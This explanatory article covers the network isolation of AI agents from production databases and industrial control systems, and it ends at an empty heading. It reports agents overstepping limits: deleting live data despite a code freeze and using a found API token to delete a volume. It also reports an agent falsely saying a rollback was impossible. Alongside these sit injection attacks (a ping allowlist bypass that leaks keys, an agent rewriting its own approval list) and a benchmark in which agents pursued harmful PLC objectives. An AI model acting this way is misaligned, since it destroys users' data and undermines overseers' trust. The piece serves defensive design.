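# Network isolation of AI agents: gateways and allowlists for production databases and industrial control systems

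## What does it mean to isolate an AI agent from a database or a plant?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an operation, software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Isolating an agent means using controls outside the model to limit which machines it can connect to and what it can do to them. The techniques come mostly from ordinary computer security. They are now a separate subject because organisations let agents read logs, query databases and change servers, and some of those systems keep a business or a water supply running.

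A production database is the live database that a running service depends on, and AI agents have already destroyed data in some of these databases. An industrial control network connects the computers that run pumps, valves and motors, so a wrong command there has physical effects. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Some operations teams already go beyond that advice by letting agents diagnose faults on live server clusters and apply the repairs (Podala Narasimha, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

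### The agent loop

Suppose a team asks an agent why a shop's checkout page has become slow. The software around the model sends it a block of text, called the context, which contains the request and a description of each available tool. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. For example, it might call "read the log" with the name of the checkout service and the last hour. An ordinary program runs the operation and appends the log lines to the context. The model processes the longer text and produces its next call, which might request the slowest database queries. A later call could restart a server. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so.

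Podala Narasimha identifies three features of this loop that matter for security. Tool results go back into the context, so they can change the next call. The model chooses each tool and its arguments while the task is running, so nobody can review the sequence of calls beforehand as they could review a program. And some agents keep notes between sessions, so one bad input can affect later sessions. In the checkout example, the log is the weak point because any program that writes to it adds text to the context, and an attacker may control one of those programs.

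### Prompt injection, and error without an attacker

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) put instructions into material that a model would later retrieve for somebody else, and called this indirect prompt injection. They found that text on a web page, even if invisible to the user, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot was open beside the page. They likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

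In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden sentence as one sequence. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will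 never be fully fixed. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a reboot. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Agents can also misread an ambiguous request, or hallucinate, filling a gap in their knowledge with a plausible invention. In a small real case that came to light in August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved that step, and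 the agent could not undo it.

The stakes at a gym are low, but the case is relevant to choosing a defence. A filter that looks for malicious text will not catch a bad call when the text is innocent, whereas a limit on what the agent can reach applies whatever caused the call.

### The database and the plant

A production database has its own accounts and permissions, and an administrator can create an account that reads three tables and changes nothing. But the management API underneath the database can create, change and delete servers, storage and backups. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful key to that API can delete the database's disk, and perhaps the backups too, without querying the database. A read-only account therefore protects little if the agent can find a cloud key in a configuration file. Podala Narasimha accordingly counts every credential within reach of the agent or its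 tools among the assets to protect.

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. In a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensor and switches the pump. Operators monitor and command many PLCs through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, and a database called a historian records the measurements over time. The widely used Purdue model arranges this equipment in levels from the machinery up to the office. The table follows the version that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published with seven partner agencies in their guidance on AI in OT.

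| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI in the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
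| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Agents and language models for workflow and data analysis |

According to the agencies, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, meaning decisions about physical safety. An agent is therefore usually at least three levels above the PLCs, and isolating it from the plant depends largely on whether any path leads from its level down to them.

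### Least privilege, complete mediation and default deny

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles behind such limits, intended for the design of shared computers. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder claimed that this mainly limits the damage from "an accident or error", which suits agents well. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The 2026 guidance contains a scenario in which a customer-support agent does this by relying on permissions it obtained at start-up, and an attacker who has taken over one of its components uses them to call account-management functions.

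Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. For an agent, the wall is the closed network, and the door is a gateway, a server between the agent and the systems it uses. The gateway authenticates and checks each call, forwards or refuses it, and logs it. The guard is often a policy engine, software that applies written rules to a request and returns allow, deny or ask-a-human. The rules are commonly an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations, with everything else refused. Engineers also apply allowlists to egress, the network traffic leaving the environment where the agent runs, so that the agent can open connections only to named destinations.

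An allowlist uses default deny, meaning that the system blocks anything not expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited E. Glaser with suggesting the rule in 1965, argued for it by comparing how allowlists and lists of forbidden operations fail. If an administrator forgets to permit a table that the agent needs, the agent's query fails and somebody notices. If the administrator instead lists forbidden operations and forgets "delete backup", the mistake goes unnoticed until an agent deletes a backup.

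Allowlists can fail when an entry permits more than its author intended. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) collect eleven attacks on agents, including one on the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable, run with any address without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

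### The confused deputy

Checking every access does not help if the system checks the wrong party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

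Every check had worked as designed. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user could then have given the compiler only rights that the user already had.

An agent with its own powerful account is in the same position as the compiler. David C considers the agent's case worse, because programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Podala Narasimha proposes that a tool should accept a call only if both the agent and the person who made the request are authorized to make it. This rule would have protected the billing file. It does less against indirect injection, where the requester may be a fully authorized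 administrator and the hostile text comes from someone else's document. For this case David C cites a stricter rule from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools that a stranger would be allowed to use.

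Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that must post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It needs write access only to that issue's comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, it needs no write access. Inferring the right permissions from the wording of each task while the context contains untrusted text remains an open research problem, though an agent with one narrow, fixed job largely avoids it.

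### Instructions and restrictions

An organisation can write "never delete records" in the text that opens the agent's context, or it can give the agent a database account without the right to delete. The account, if its permissions are right, rejects every delete statement regardless of what the context contains. The written instruction only adds text to the input of a statistical prediction, so the agent may not follow it, even though the two may look like the same rule in a policy document. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about training a model never to do something. The guarantee holds with some probability, which depends on the input, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%.

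Podala Narasimha bases a design on this difference. He assumes that the attacker already controls every tool choice, and accepts only protections that still hold under that assumption. He supports the design with argument and worked examples but reports no measured attack rates. Instructions are still useful because they can reduce the number of bad calls that reach the barrier. The six agencies recommend both explicit "do-not-do" rules and constraints that agents cannot override.

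The agent must also be unable to change its own restrictions. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that it could edit. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which injected text made the agent add malicious commands to the list, so that they ran without approval.

Even a well-placed restriction enforces only what its author wrote. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, the basic permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a service are running, but they cannot also stop it from setting that number to zero, which would switch the service off. Podala Narasimha shows that blocking zero requires a second rule that inspects the value in the request.

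### Three arrangements

Without isolation, an AI agent connects directly to the database or control network, and data can flow both ways. The agent holds the password and can do anything its account permits with a single tool call. David C advises designers to estimate the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the same tools.

In the second arrangement, the agent connects only to a gateway, which in turn connects to the asset. The credentials stay on the asset's side of the gateway. The worst the agent can do is then limited to the worst sequence of calls that the gateway's rules allow, which may still be bad if the rules are loose. This limit holds only if no direct connection remains, because a password that someone forgot to remove or an open network route would let the agent bypass the gateway.

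In the third arrangement, selected data is copied out of the asset, and the agent can reach only the copy. Its calls cannot alter the live system because they never reach it. The agent can still leak or misread the copy, and a person who acts on its mistaken advice carries the error into the live system. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that false information from a model can lead to unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage. The copy also goes out of date, and the agent cannot repair anything. Exported logs and query statistics might be enough to find out why the checkout page is slow, but restarting the server would require either a gateway or a person.

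## What has gone wrong when agents could reach production databases?

AI agents deleted live data at SaaStr in July 2025, at DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and at PocketOS in April 2026. In all three cases the agent could reach the live system directly, without a gateway, and no attacker was involved. Most of the detail comes from the customers who lost the data. Replit and Railway, the suppliers in two of the cases, have confirmed the deletions.

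### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, was using it to build an app for that community. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

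Lemkin had declared a code and action freeze, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at that time used one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could delete the live records through the connection it used to test the app, without having to find a password. SaaStr's team had not realised this. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results.

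The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, Lemkin wrote in an 18 July post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin later played down the damage, heise online reported. The data was real but the app was a demo, and he put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

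Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July, in a post that NDTV carried, that the agent had deleted production data. He called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The claims about the eleven warnings and the empty queries come from SaaStr's account, some of which repeats what the agent wrote about itself.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, gives the detailed account of this loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He dates the deletion to about 11 pm on Thursday 26 February 2026. The incident is often listed under March because the press picked it up then. For example, the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), is dated 7 March.

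The accident involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. The command `terraform plan` shows the proposed changes, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with the help of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent advised him to keep the new site apart from the infrastructure of his course platform. He combined the two anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Then:

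1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent, and the agent started creating everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
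4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The state file now listed the course platform, and Terraform deleted the platform.

According to Fortune (2026), the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion became possible only after the missing file was restored.

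The deletion removed the platform's network, servers and database, including 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table held 1,943,200 rows. The automatic snapshots were gone too. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He does not name the credential that the agent used, but the tools on his computer evidently had enough permissions to delete the whole platform. Nobody else has confirmed the sequence, but Grigorev has little reason to invent it, since he concludes that "This incident was my fault".

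### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes giving a routine job to Cursor, an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, in the staging environment, a version of the service used for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and then tried to delete a volume (the disk that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

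The agent searched for an API token, a string that authorises whoever presents it, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's management API, and Railway's system deleted the production volume along with its backups. The whole thing took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

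The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he calls 23 April the day before the incident. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

According to Crane, Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported his 27 April post saying that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

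Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request, the stored token and the immediate deletion. He adds that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen.

The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and he mentions none on what it can do there. If there were no such limits, a token for managing the production project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's database.

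### Management APIs, stray credentials and backups

The PocketOS agent sent a web request to the hosting company, whose software deleted the disk under the database. A read-only database account and a filter that refused destructive SQL queries would not have helped, because the agent never queried the database. DataTalks.Club lost its data in much the same way, since Terraform works by calling the AWS management API. Only the SaaStr agent acted on the database itself. The boundary around a production database therefore has to include the management API, which the agent should either be unable to reach or reach only through a gateway that checks each operation.

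The PocketOS case also involved a stray credential. Grigorev knew that his agent could run Terraform, but Crane had never given his agent the token and did not know what the token allowed. A list of the permissions granted to the agent would have omitted the token. To find out what an agent can do, an organisation has to search every file and setting the agent can read for working credentials, then check what each one permits.

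Better tools do not remove this problem on their own. Railway offers an MCP server where users log in through a browser and choose which projects an agent may manage. The tokens are short-lived and are not stored on disk. Abdelwahab claims that, because the server has a set of predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the PocketOS agent called the raw API with a token from a file. A well-designed server does not block that route while such a token remains accessible.

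Backups need isolation too, because a backup protects against an agent only if the credentials that can delete the database cannot also delete the backup. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also removed the backups that the customer could see. AWS and Railway restored the data from copies that neither founder had known he could count on, and Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated job also restores a backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it to check that the backup works.

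A delay before deletion would also have helped PocketOS. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. This is a failure of complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access, because the safeguard didn't cover the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there.

The table compares the cases by the controls that would have mattered.

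| | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app, then change nothing | Move a website, then delete duplicates | Routine job in staging |
| Access used | The app's own database connection | The founder's Terraform and AWS tools | A token from an unrelated file |
| Would an SQL filter have seen it? | Probably | No | No |
| Control that would have stopped the deletion | A separate development database, and no right to change the live one | A separate AWS account for the new site, or no right for the agent to run `destroy` | No token within reach, or a token that could only manage domains |
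| Control that would have limited the loss | A rollback that the user had already tested | Backups outside Terraform's control | Delayed deletion, and an independent backup |

### Why the written prohibitions failed

Lemkin's code freeze consisted of messages in the agent's context. It did not change the database connection, so any destructive command the model produced would still run. SaaStr concluded that it was impossible to enforce a true freeze on Replit at the time.

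The PocketOS agent also worked under written rules, and it quoted two of them in its reply to Crane. One was never to guess, which applied to the deletion, and the agent admitted breaking it. The other forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. That rule did not clearly apply, since deleting a disk through a hosting company's API is not a git command, so a model could have followed it to the letter and still sent the request. If the token had lacked the right to delete volumes, Railway's server would have rejected the request however the model had interpreted its rules. Crane also concludes that enforcement has to sit in the token system and the API.

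Replit has since stopped relying on the instruction and now withholds the permission. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only replica. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so this safeguard depends on the user's attention.

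The DataTalks.Club incident shows that such attention can fail to protect a database. Grigorev saw the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy` and could have stopped it. But the reason given sounded sensible, and he did not look at a list of what the command would delete, which would have included the course database. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself.

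Software restrictions can also have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent in Cursor deleted files and shut down programs that were running after the user had told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforces Plan Mode, which it markets as limiting agents to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. Organisations therefore have to test a restriction before relying on it.

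### Could a person have done the same?

Many engineers read these stories as ordinary carelessness with access rights. The Daily WTF, a site that collects examples of bad programming, criticised Crane for keeping an all-powerful token in a file. On a Hacker News thread by dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, the commenter grizmaldi argued that it does not matter whether a person or a bot runs Terraform, because `plan` and `apply` are separate commands so that somebody reads the plan in between.

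This reading is largely right about the remedy. Every control in the table would also have stopped a tired employee, and none requires understanding language models. A person in a hurry could have run `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file, or tested an app on the live database. The agents added speed, initiative and the use of credentials they had found.

Speed explains the least about what went wrong. The volume disappeared in nine seconds, but it would have disappeared just as quickly if an engineer had sent the same request. An agent shortens the time between an error and the next command, which leaves people less time to object. But at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was following the work, had time to object, and still let the command run.

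The agent's own initiative matters more, since at PocketOS nobody wanted anything deleted and at SaaStr the user had forbidden all changes. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. He also thinks that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on. This fits what happened at PocketOS, but he offers no data comparing agents with people, and his employer has an interest in where the blame falls. DataTalks.Club is a weaker example because Grigorev had asked for a deletion and accepted the method, and the agent had given him the advice that would have prevented the loss.

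Only the PocketOS agent used a credential it had found. An employee who is stuck might also hunt for a key, but most would know that using a stranger's key to delete a disk could get them fired. A commenter on The Daily WTF said that a junior developer who had done this would be fired, or at least badly embarrassed. An agent also reads many files in its normal work, so it is more likely to find a forgotten token that might have gone unnoticed for years. That is a plausible inference from one case. If it is right, agents make old mistakes with access rights more dangerous but don't create a new kind of mistake.

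The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of what happened or why. After the deletion, Crane's agent answered an angry question with what he treats as a written confession, but the model generated that answer by the same process of prediction that produced the deletion request. The SaaStr agent's statement about rollback was wrong. Server logs and the text of the request are better evidence of what an agent did, though they don't show why it did it.

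### Later cases and the missing failure rate

Similar reports continued through 2026. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

Two cases from the autumn concern files rather than databases. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. The backup system had failed, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. It is unclear whether the agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human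 factor", not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that TV4's programme director did not rule out AI.

In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while checking page numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. The television company has to edit the whole season again because it had no usable backup.

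An organisation cannot use these reports to estimate how likely its own agent is to delete something. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed with similar access and no harm, which nobody publishes. The count could be too low, because companies that restore their data quietly never appear in it, or too high, because it may include disputed cases, such as the Swedish one, in which a person was at fault. Comparing agents with human staff would require the same figures for people, who have also been deleting production databases for decades.

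## Why is direct access to industrial controllers dangerous?

AWS and Railway could restore the deleted databases from copies, but broken machinery has to be repaired or replaced. In an attack that the security company Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026, an intruder changed valve settings in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacements did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. The account gives no sign that AI was involved, but an agent with the same access could have sent the same settings.

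### Physical effects and timing

A PLC repeatedly and automatically compares sensor readings with a target, called the set point, and adjusts valves and motors accordingly. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of an operator who accidentally enters a set point of 100 instead of 10. The PLC then works towards 100, as programmed. The operator can correct the entry a minute later, but that does not undo physical effects that have already happened, such as a tank overflowing.

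NIST's other example of an accident is an engineer who changes the production environment, thinking it is the development environment. The agent at PocketOS made much the same mistake when it guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

The effects also spread beyond the owner's property. In 2000, a man used a radio transmitter to interfere with sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, up to 46 times after the local government had turned him down for a job. About 264,000 gallons (a million litres) of raw sewage ran into rivers and parks.

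Ordinary IT remedies can make problems worse in industrial systems. Restarting a server is a reasonable response to a slow checkout page, but NIST warns that rebooting may be unacceptable in operational technology (OT), where staff often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Security measures can also do harm if they get in an operator's way during an emergency, so a barrier built for an agent should not block the operator's access to the emergency controls.

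Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer designs let the two communicate, so an agent that can reach the controls may also be able to reach the safety system meant to limit the damage from its mistakes.

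### Protocols without authentication

A production database normally requires a password or key before it runs a query. According to NIST, many industrial protocols, the message formats that computers use to communicate with PLCs, have no authentication at any level, and most have no built-in way to detect whether a message was altered in transit. A PLC using a protocol without authentication cannot distinguish the engineer's workstation from any other computer on the network, so any computer that can reach the PLC can command it unless another setting blocks the command.

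The agent at PocketOS had to find a token first, but an agent with direct access to a PLC that requires no credentials can skip that step. Searching files for stray credentials therefore does not protect such a PLC.

Secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades, according to CISA guidance published on 10 February 2026 and reported by the government technology news site MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why so few use them. The obstacles were cost, complexity and operational risk, according to *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) by WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, says in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* that the secure versions can be too fragile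 to adopt at scale. OT equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years and may lack the memory or computing power for added security. WaterISAC expects the industry to be working around the old protocols for decades.

Until then, protection has to come from limiting what can reach the controller. NIST describes how an Iranian company gained remote access in 2013 to a computer that controlled the SCADA system of the Bowman Dam in New York State. The intruder could see the water level and the state of the sluice gate but could not move the gate, because its control happened to be disconnected for maintenance.

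### How PLCBench tested agents on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI agent with network access could get toward causing physical harm. It used real PLCs connected to simulated plants, a setup called hardware-in-the-loop. For example, a computer calculated the level in a tank and sent it to the PLC as a sensor reading, and the PLC's commands then changed the simulated level.

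The team combined four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, with four processes:

- a single tank with a controlled level
- a heated process with a controlled temperature
- a mixing and evaporation process in which level and temperature affect each other
- four linked tanks

Five models each attempted every combination three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and a limited view of how the process responded. It had ordinary programming tools and public software for industrial protocols. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, which stored value controlled which pump, or what the PLC's program did. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

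Zhou and colleagues checked each set-up before testing it. They left it running for an hour to confirm that it did not reach the harmful condition by itself, then used a script with inside knowledge to confirm that the condition was reachable. They scored the runs from network and process records and ignored the agents' own claims. A run succeeded if the agent held the harmful condition for 30 seconds without a break.

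| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Wrote a value that the process depended on | 137 | 4 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

The models succeeded in 31.3% of runs overall, but they differed so much that this average is a poor guide to the risk. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once with every pairing of PLC and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. An explicit refusal counted as a run without impact, so a low figure may partly reflect refusals rather than inability.

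### Where the agents failed

Agents read valid data in 118 of 120 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi ones. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read any valid data from the latter two PLCs. Each protocol was tested on only one controller, so the experiment cannot show whether the protocol or something else about the set-up caused the difficulty.

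An unfamiliar interface is weak protection. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol, an agent made a write that affected the process in all 60 runs. They describe the difficulty of the PLCs' interfaces as friction, which delays an agent but does not reliably stop it.

A further 62 runs changed a value that the process depended on but missed the final objective. The PLC's program was still running and often counteracted the change. The linked tanks were the hardest case, because the agent had to keep one tank very full and another about half full while water moved between them. It succeeded in 11 of the 33 runs that made a relevant write, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

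The protective logic in the laboratory programs left gaps. In the heated process, the harmful range began at 130°C, but the automatic trip acted only above 135°C. Of the 36 runs that made a relevant write in this process, 20 sustained the objective. A trip that prevents the worst outcome can still allow harm below its threshold, and plant engineers would need to look for such gaps whether or not they use AI.

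The agents did better when they had more information. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, covering two of the PLCs and three of the processes, with more detailed readings and recent history. All 90 runs produced valid reads under both conditions, so access to the PLC was not the obstacle. Among runs that made a process-relevant write, 44.2% (38 of 86) went on to sustain the objective with the basic readings, compared with 64.0% (57 of 89) with the added detail and history. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an association, and the repeated runs cover only part of the full experiment.

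### Read-only access

In Zhou and colleagues' set-ups, almost nothing in the controller stopped an agent that could read a PLC from also writing to it. Of the 142 runs that achieved a valid read, 141 also made a write that the PLC accepted, and 137 changed something relevant to the process. The agents were trying to write, so these figures do not show that an agent asked only to read would start changing values. But in set-ups like these, a manager who let an agent read a PLC and told it never to write would be relying almost entirely on the agent to follow that instruction.

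Read-only access therefore has to be enforced outside the controller. A firewall or gateway could pass requests for data and refuse commands, or the plant could export its data so that the agent never contacts the PLC. Zhou and colleagues also propose limiting which values a session may change and rejecting changes that conflict with the current state of the process. They recommend independent safety mechanisms that do not rely on values an intruder could alter through the same interface. They did not test any of these defences.

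They also advise keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write to the controllers. An agent that has a detailed copy of the plant's data but no path to the controls cannot act on what it learns. The copy still needs protection because someone else who obtains it may have such a path. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that attackers could use centralised operational data to cause more precisely targeted damage.

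### Limits of the experiment

The test conditions in PLCBench mostly made the agents' task easier than a real attack would be. The PLCs were deliberately writable laboratory equipment, and the agents already had a network connection to them, which a well-segmented plant would deny. Each run involved one controller and a simplified process, with no operator watching. The simulation also could not show whether real equipment would have broken, or how a disturbance would spread through a whole plant.

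Other rules made the task harder. The agents could not reprogram or stop the controllers, the system limited how often they could send requests, and each run lasted at most an hour. A real attacker would face none of those restrictions. It is hard to say how they balance against the simplifications that made the task easier, so 31.3% should not be read as the chance of a successful attack on a plant.

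For organisations that want a helpful agent, the most important limitation is that every agent in the experiment had instructions to do harm, so the results do not show how often a well-meant agent makes a dangerous mistake.

### AI-assisted intrusions in 2026

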